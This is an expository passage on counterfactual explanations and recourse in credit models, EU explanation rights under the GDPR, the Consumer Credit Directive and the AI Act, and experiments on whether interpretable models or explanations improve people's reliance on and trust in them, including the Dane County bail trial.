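Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind, in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one in future, without the company having to disclose its model. Their method looks for altered data x′ that minimise

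λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score that would produce the desired decision. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the second is the distance between the altered and real data. The software keeps raising λ, which gives the first term more weight, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

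To compare changes in different inputs, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the middle value.

The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 34%, one missed payment and a 38% risk of default, and the target is a risk of 20%. Suppose the MAD is 8 points for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments, and the software tries only whole numbers. If λ is 10, missing the target adds only 0.3 to the total, which is less than any useful change would add, so the best answer is to change nothing. If λ is 1,000, the best answer is no missed payments and a ratio of 33%, but the risk is then 20.6% and the lender would refuse again. If λ is 10,000, the ratio falls to 32%, again with no missed payments, and the lender would approve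 the application.

The lender would also approve a ratio of 16% with the missed payment still on the record. The software's distance measure determines which of these two answers is nearer.

| Measure of distance | Ratio of 16%, missed payment kept | Ratio of 32%, no missed payment | Nearer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw changes | 18 | 3 | 32% |
| MADs of 8 points and 1 payment | 2.25 | 1.25 | 32% |
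| MADs of 8 points and 0.4 payments | 2.25 | 2.75 | 16% |
| Number of inputs changed | 1 | 2 | 16% |

The two answers are equally close when the distance measure treats one missed payment as equal to 16 points of debt. Nothing in the model or the data shows that this weighting is right. The formula also fails if more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero and someone has to choose another number to divide by.

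Two of the four measures select the 32% answer. That answer helps the applicant only if the missed payment was the bank's mistake, because a real missed payment can't be undone. The software can't determine from its data whether the bank made a mistake.

### Recourse, and people who have none

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) dealt with this problem in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* by searching only among changes that a person can make. Their method applies to linear models, including scorecards, and finds the cheapest set of changes a:

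minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) reaching the desired side of the threshold and a belonging to A(x)

A(x) is the list of changes open to that person. For the refused applicant, it contains every whole-number cut in the debt ratio and no change to missed payments. The lender approves when

0.05 × (debt ratio) + 0.8 × (missed payments) ≤ 1.61

so with one missed payment the smallest sufficient cut is 18 points, to a ratio of 16%. This is called an integer program because the changes come in whole steps. A solver for such problems either finds the cheapest answer or proves that there isn't one. The proof matters, because an ordinary search that finds nothing may simply have stopped too early.

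The lender will refuse someone with three missed payments whatever they do, at least until the missed payments drop off their record. Those payments alone add 2.4, which is above 1.61, so this person would have a 35% risk of default even with no debt.

Ustun and colleagues used the method to audit credit models they had trained on real data. They found that some people had no recourse, and that common modelling practices substantially affected who had it. A penalty that shortens a model may remove the inputs people could have changed and leave ones they can't, such as age and past defaults. A readable model can therefore leave people with no recourse, as the three-rule list for Broward County does for anyone with more than three prior offences.

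### Changing an input in real life

Even a change on the list of possible actions may not have the effect the software predicts. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) give several reasons in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Their criticisms also apply to the lists of reasons that American lenders send, since both kinds of explanation mention only a few of the model's inputs.

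Counterfactual explanations assume that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action. The refused applicant could lower the debt ratio by paying off debt or by earning more. But a new job with better pay would also reset the applicant's time in employment, which many credit models use as an input. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a proposal to fix this by modeling how inputs affect one another and recommending actions instead of changes to input values. This requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which a lender is unlikely to have.

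Another assumption is that the data can show how hard a change is. A MAD of 8 points measures how much applicants differ from each other, not how hard it would be for any one of them to pay off that much debt. Barocas and colleagues also object to treating inputs as if they affected only the loan decision. An applicant who cancelled their health insurance to pay off debt faster might get the loan and still be worse off.

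The model also has to stay the same while the person acts on the advice. Suppose the refused applicant spends a year cutting the ratio to 16%, and meanwhile the lender lowers its threshold from a 20% risk to 15%. Applicants with one missed payment would then need a ratio of about 9%, so the lender would refuse the loan again. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then bear the risk of conditions changing.

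Some of these problems would be smaller if the lender knew more about the applicant's life, such as whether a better-paid job was available. Barocas and colleagues point out that this is paradoxical, because an explanation meant to respect people's autonomy would require them to reveal more about themselves and let the lender decide what is good for them. If the lender instead picks from the many true counterfactuals without asking, it has a great deal of power over what the applicant does next.

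### Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision was wrong

Recourse helps a person get a better outcome next time, without challenging the original decision. The CJEU, however, based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision already made. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations are poorly suited to contesting decisions. They count a decision as contestable if the person has information that gives them grounds to demand that it be revoked. The information doesn't have to prove an error, but it must show a serious enough possibility of one to trigger a review.

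Counterfactuals are most promising for contesting discrimination. "You would have been offered an interview if you were white" is strong evidence by itself. But software that searches for recourse will never produce this sentence, because it leaves out inputs that people can't change. Most counterfactuals that help someone contest a decision are useless as advice. In CK's case, examples would be counterfactuals about age, address and sex.

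Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with six there are 63. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones without saying anything false.

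In other cases, people need expert knowledge to recognise the error. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and rates a vegan patient, Yaojun, as high risk. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He would need to know all this to recognise the error from the counterfactual.

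Their last example is an applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt ratio on file. Whether a counterfactual exposes such a mistake depends on which input it mentions. If the fictional lender recorded a ratio of 34% for someone whose real ratio is 12%, telling them that 16% would have been low enough reveals the error. If the ratio is correct at 32% and the recorded missed payment is the error, the same statement, though true, does not reveal it, and neither would a list of reasons that named only debt.

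Huang and Grote recommend simply showing people the data on file. This works for both mistakes, and the ruling in CK's case confirms that EU law already entitles people to see their data. Huang and Grote's criticism is therefore less serious for wrong data than for discrimination or patterns that don't fit the person, where seeing the data isn't enough.

For those cases, they propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Someone who suspects their postcode counted against them could enter a different one and see whether the decision changes. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the company. It also partly avoids the theorem about explanations of single decisions, because each query returns the model's actual decision on a case the person chose.

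The limit on queries is meant to protect privacy and trade secrets. Someone who knows that less debt never hurts an application could use seven queries to find the fictional lender's threshold for applicants with one missed payment, halving the range of possible ratios each time. Seven more would find the threshold for applicants with no missed payments, and these two thresholds make up most of the model. Rebuilding a model with hundreds of inputs would take far more queries. The limit is therefore hardest to justify for complex models, whose users have the most questions.

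People may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also want them to have help from case workers who understand the model, the law and the field. This would be expensive, and they don't say how much expense would be reasonable. They also acknowledge that people who learn how a model works can manipulate it, and that privileged people are usually better placed to do so. Their firmest conclusion is that sending out a counterfactual by itself is not a cheap way to make decisions contestable.

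### The explanation rights now in force

EU law now contains three overlapping rights to an explanation.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Consumer credit, if the assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Significant and based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems |
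| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, including a scoring agency | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect so far |

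*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, matters most for borrowers. The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee approves the refusal. Borrowers can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the borrower without delay, disclose that it used automated processing and explain how to contest the result.

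The directive doesn't mention counterfactuals, and lenders will probably look to the ruling in CK's case to see what a clear explanation requires. The directive makes lenders responsible for the explanation, but the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case that they generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. Many lenders will therefore need contracts that oblige agencies to supply this information. Consumers depend on national laws to put the directive into effect, so those in a country that passes its law late may have to wait.

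CK's contract would probably fall outside the directive, because paying monthly for a phone service isn't normally a form of credit. Article 86 of the AI Act could help here. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in one of the act's annexes, if the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk. If a phone company employee refused a contract after considering such a system's score among other things, Article 86 might give the customer their only right to an explanation.

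Article 86 covers a narrow set of cases. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc has published an argument that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. It also doesn't cover models that fall outside the legal definition of AI, which may exclude some scorecards. The other two rights don't depend on that definition.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 by delaying three sections of the act's Chapter III. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*). Read by itself, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general date of application (Holistic AI, *Article 113*).

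But the right applies only to high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

The amended rule on existing systems is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is already in use before the new date, the companies that supply and use it must follow the act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date, though the act's bans on certain practices still apply. The rule has no exception for Article 86, so a refused customer probably can't rely on that article today, and may never be able to if the company keeps its old model. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include a European court's tool for predicting reoffending, must comply by 2 August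 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

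## Whether interpretability improves people's trust: the house-price experiment and its successors

People who recommend interpretable models often say that these models improve trust. This can mean that people trust a readable model more, that they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, or that experts who read it find its faults before anyone uses it. Evidence for one of these claims may count against another. For example, if seeing a formula made loan officers trust every model more, they would accept more wrong decisions as well as more right ones.

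Researchers have mostly tested claims about trust and reliance by studying people who make decisions with a model's help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how these studies measure their results. It uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, and a person can do both with the same model.

### Guessing apartment prices with a model's help

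Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, isolated the effect of readability by presenting the same predictions in different ways. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. The shorter version of the model had two inputs:

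price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

The two-input version of the model predicts a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. The longer version kept the same weights for those inputs and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. When rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two versions' predictions were the same for almost every apartment in the study.

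In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs, and either saw its weights or didn't. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so any difference between the four groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

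The last two apartments were traps, because the model gives bathrooms so much weight that it overprices a small apartment with several of them. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-input model priced at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and a predicted price of about $1.5 million.

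People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so the short formula was simulatable in Lipton's sense. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights, so fully disclosing how a model works can make its predictions harder to anticipate than hiding it.

Being able to anticipate the model didn't lead people to use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, the group that saw the two-input formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than the group with the hidden eight-input model. All four groups did better than people without a model, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Those who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people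 and prices closer to the American average.

The most surprising result was that, in both experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom trap apartment than people who couldn't. The results were less clear for the two-bathroom apartment, where people who saw the weights didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction but gave estimates further from the real price. People without a model did better on this apartment than any group that had one.

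Participants therefore relied too little on the model for ordinary apartments and too much on it for unusual ones. Showing them the formula didn't correct the under-reliance, and it made the over-reliance worse.

### Why seeing the formula could hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Someone who could see the formula would work out about $1.5 million for the apartment with three bathrooms and adjust from there. People who couldn't see it guessed too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and so they started from a more sensible number.

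The other suspected cause was information overload. People who are working through a formula may pay less attention to the apartment itself.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the starting point. Participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

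weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one, or between people told that the hidden model's predictions came from a model and those told they came from a "human expert". People who saw the weights were also no longer worse at correcting the model's errors.

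In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-input model, and the researchers no longer asked them to guess its predictions. Half saw a message pointing out that a trap apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices when there was no message. With the message, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

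These results fit the idea that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. Someone multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 may not stop to ask why a one-bedroom apartment has three. But "overload" may be the wrong word, because the two-input formula contains only three numbers, and the number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people noticed errors.

People may also learn to value apartments the way the model does, which would make them likely to repeat its mistakes. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-input formula gave estimates for a new apartment that were closer to the model's prediction, even before they had seen that prediction.

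The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. Their fourth experiment supports the warning, but they knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A lender would need a way to detect unusual applications, such as a second model. Such a warning would probably not have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia model, because asthma is too common to look unusual.

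### From apartments to loans and bail

Estimating a house price differs from deciding whether to grant a loan or release someone from jail. Participants received a flat payment of between $1 and $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for a good estimate. Bad estimates also harmed nobody. Participants chose a number on a scale, while a loan officer decides which side of a threshold an applicant belongs on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one type of model on one task, and that other tasks and more expert users might give different results.

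The suspected mechanism could still operate at a bank. A loan officer checking the fictional lender's sum for an applicant with a debt ratio of 90% might confirm that 0.05 × 90 is 4.5 and refuse the loan, without noticing that the form lists the applicant's monthly income as annual income. An officer who saw only "high risk" might have looked at the form to find out why. Field research is needed to find out whether professionals do this in real cases. One of the few randomised trials of a readable model in a court took place in Wisconsin.

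### The Dane County trial

At the first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to set cash bail. In 2017 the county introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the openly published scoring system. It rates a defendant's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

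Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report on a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and the recommendation in only a random half of hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the allocation essentially random.

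The scores changed some decisions. The table shows what commissioners decided for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Before their cases ended, 28% of people in the group with the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a gap that chance could easily produce. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

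### Whether the score improved the commissioners' decisions

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases to compare commissioners' decisions with and without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when commissioners didn't see it and 75.5% when they did. In most of the disagreements in both groups, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond.

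It is hard to tell which of these decisions were right, because when a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Random allocation still makes it possible to compare errors between the two groups, since both should contain about the same number of people who would offend on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 700 of whom get signature bonds. In the group without the score, 150 of those 700 commit a crime, compared with 130 in the group with it. Commissioners with the score must therefore have set bail for about 20 more people who would have offended and about 20 fewer who would not have. That would be about 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

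In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate and no sign that commissioners overruled the PSA mainly when it was wrong. Following the PSA in every case would have meant setting cash bail for more people who didn't need it, especially non-white people, so moving towards its recommendations was not clearly desirable. The best rule the researchers found for when to show commissioners the recommendation was to show it only for people with high scores on all three risks, which would have reduced errors by only about one case in 100.

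Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons why outcomes didn't change. The PSA didn't distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court dates only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail decisions also seem to have had little influence on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes.

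Because the comparison group received no score, the trial shows what happened when commissioners got a readable score, but not whether readability itself mattered. Testing that would require giving every commissioner the same score and showing its factors and points to only half of them. The trial does show that publishing a model's factors is not enough to make it useful, so readability is not a reliable sign of quality.

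The results could also depend on who makes the decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show how judges' biases could change the estimated effect of such a score.

The county extended the PSA before the results were available. In the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020, staff would provide the scores for every eligible defendant in custody.

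Adding explanations to the score might not have helped. The title of a 2022 laboratory study of how judges respond to counterfactual explanations of the PSA, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, sums up the difficulty. A refused borrower can use the information that a lower debt ratio would have led to approval, but a judge has to decide about the defendant in court, not a hypothetical one with fewer convictions.

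### What explanations add across many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles reporting experiments in which people classified cases with an AI system's help. XAI stands for explainable AI. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which makes experiments with different tasks comparable.

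| Comparison | Participants | Gain in accuracy, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 |

If people's accuracy on a task typically varies by 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.52 equals about five points and a gain of 0.09 about one. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the advice rather than the explanations.

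Even the estimated gain of 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the greatest risk of bias, for example from poor methods or selective reporting, and 0.05 in the most careful studies, where it was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.15. Feature attributions produced a gain of 0.11 and counterfactual explanations a loss of 0.02, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. The effect also varied a good deal between studies, so explanations may help with some tasks and do harm in others.

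Accuracy doesn't show whether people accepted more correct advice or caught more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, reports the two separately. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

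A score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at judging advice. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people follow 70% of its correct advice and overrule 40% of its wrong advice. They respond appropriately in 56 + 8 = 64 cases. If an explanation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, they respond appropriately in 60 + 7 = 67 cases. The score rises by three points, although they catch seven errors instead of eight. If the system were usually wrong, the same change would lower the score.

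This matters most for people harmed by a model's mistakes. A bank might be pleased that its loan officers now get 67 cases right instead of 64, but those officers have also become less likely to overrule the model, and an applicant it wrongly refuses depends on them to do so.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article, reports a similar result from another experiment. AI recommendations improved people's decisions when they came without reasons. Adding a narrative explanation made people follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve the decisions.

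### Whether people trust explained models more

There is better evidence that explanations raise trust slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Most of the studies used questionnaires to measure trust, so the result reflects what people said about a system more than what they did with it.

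Trust in a system can depend more on who built it than on how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it did little to change their attitude. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit. Similarly, some defendants might distrust COMPAS because a company sells it, even if the company published the formula.

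Trust that comes from an explanation may not be warranted. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" and didn't judge each one on its content. Trust formed this way fails Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust. When the AI system was wrong, participants performed best with the versions they least liked and trusted.

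*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) distinguishes between feeling informed and understanding the model. In its experiment, people who used interfaces with explanations trusted the AI system more and over-relied on it more. Those who trusted it more accepted more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice, so they performed no better overall. However, people who did well on an objective test of which inputs mattered to the model tended to make better decisions with it. This is only a correlation, and more capable people may do well on both. But it suggests that designers should test whether people understood an explanation instead of asking whether they found it useful.

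### Whether an explanation makes a refusal seem fair

For the people a model refuses, what matters is whether they accept its decision as fair, because they don't choose whether to rely on it. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants played loan applicants who could respond to an AI model's decisions by improving their qualifications and applying again. Afterwards they wrote why the model seemed fair or unfair.

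Transparency was only one of their many reasons. Some compared their results with those of other applicants, and others with their own earlier results. Some thought the model was fair because credit scores are a good guide to whether people repay. Others thought loans should go to those who need them, and one complained that the model favoured people who "generally don't need loans in the first place". A clearer explanation would not answer that objection, and might strengthen it by confirming that the model works as the critic suspects.

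These comments show what people consider when they judge fairness. They don't show whether explaining a refusal would make it seem fairer, because the researchers didn't compare applicants who received explanations with applicants who didn't. They also can't show how people would react to an explanation that contains very little information. If refused applicants behave like the users who took any explanation as a sign of competence, an almost empty one might satisfy many of them. But those users were deciding whether to trust advice they were free to reject, and someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to read the explanation critically. CK, for example, was not satisfied with the little that Dun & Bradstreet told her.

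Researchers could settle the matter with an experiment that gave some refused applicants no reason, some a vague one such as "your application did not meet our criteria", and some the true principal reasons. If the vague reason made refusals seem as fair as the true reasons did, lenders could reduce complaints without telling applicants anything useful. Fewer applicants would then check their records for mistakes, although the American duty to give reasons is partly meant to prompt such checks. Surveys that ask applicants how fair a lender is would therefore be a poor way to judge its explanations.

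### Experts who look for faults before use

The claim that readable models help experts find faults rests mainly on individual cases, such as the asthma error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found another while designing their experiment. They saw from the model's $350,000 weight on bathrooms that it would overprice small apartments with many bathrooms, and they used such apartments to test whether participants would notice its errors. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Yet participants who saw the same formula were less likely to notice the errors.

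The researchers studied the whole model for as long as they wanted, looking for cases where it would fail. Participants had to price one apartment at a time. An auditor who examines a credit model before a bank uses it is more like the researchers, while a loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the participants. A readable model could therefore be worth requiring for the auditor's sake, even if the officer would do better with the formula hidden.

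Defenders of interpretable models can also object that most experiments on reliance imitate real work poorly. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, argues that researchers largely neglect realistic decision-making scenarios. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), for example, Mechanical Turk workers predicted how defendants would behave before trial. At least 75% of their earlier tasks had to have been accepted, but they didn't need any experience of courts. Such people may not know enough about a subject to notice when a model gives a factor a suspicious weight.

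Haag's results are also weaker evidence against interpretable models than they may seem, because most of the experiments used post-hoc explanations of a black box. Haag suggests that future research compare these explanations with interpretable models. Rudin, who rejects post-hoc explanations, could reply that the experiments show their failure.

This defence has limits. The Dane County commissioners were professionals who handled real cases for two and a half years, and their decisions didn't measurably improve, though their task was to use the score, not inspect it. Experts can also disagree about a model's faults, as the doctors who reviewed the intensive-care model did.

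The examples of experts finding faults are also a biased sample, because researchers can publish only the errors that someone noticed. The asthma case shows that reading a model can reveal a dangerous fault, but not how often it does. To estimate that, someone would have to plant errors in several models, give some auditors a readable version and others a black box with explanations and unlimited test cases, and count how many errors each group found. Auditors with the black box might do fairly well, because they could run the model on a pneumonia patient with and without asthma and see the risk fall. But they would have to think of testing asthma first, whereas someone reading the curves would come across it anyway.

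Readable models also make it easier to act on a fault once someone finds it. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to look for scoring and recommendation rules that are better than the PSA's and just as transparent. If the county adopted such rules, a defence lawyer could compare them with the old ones and see exactly which defendants would get a different recommendation.
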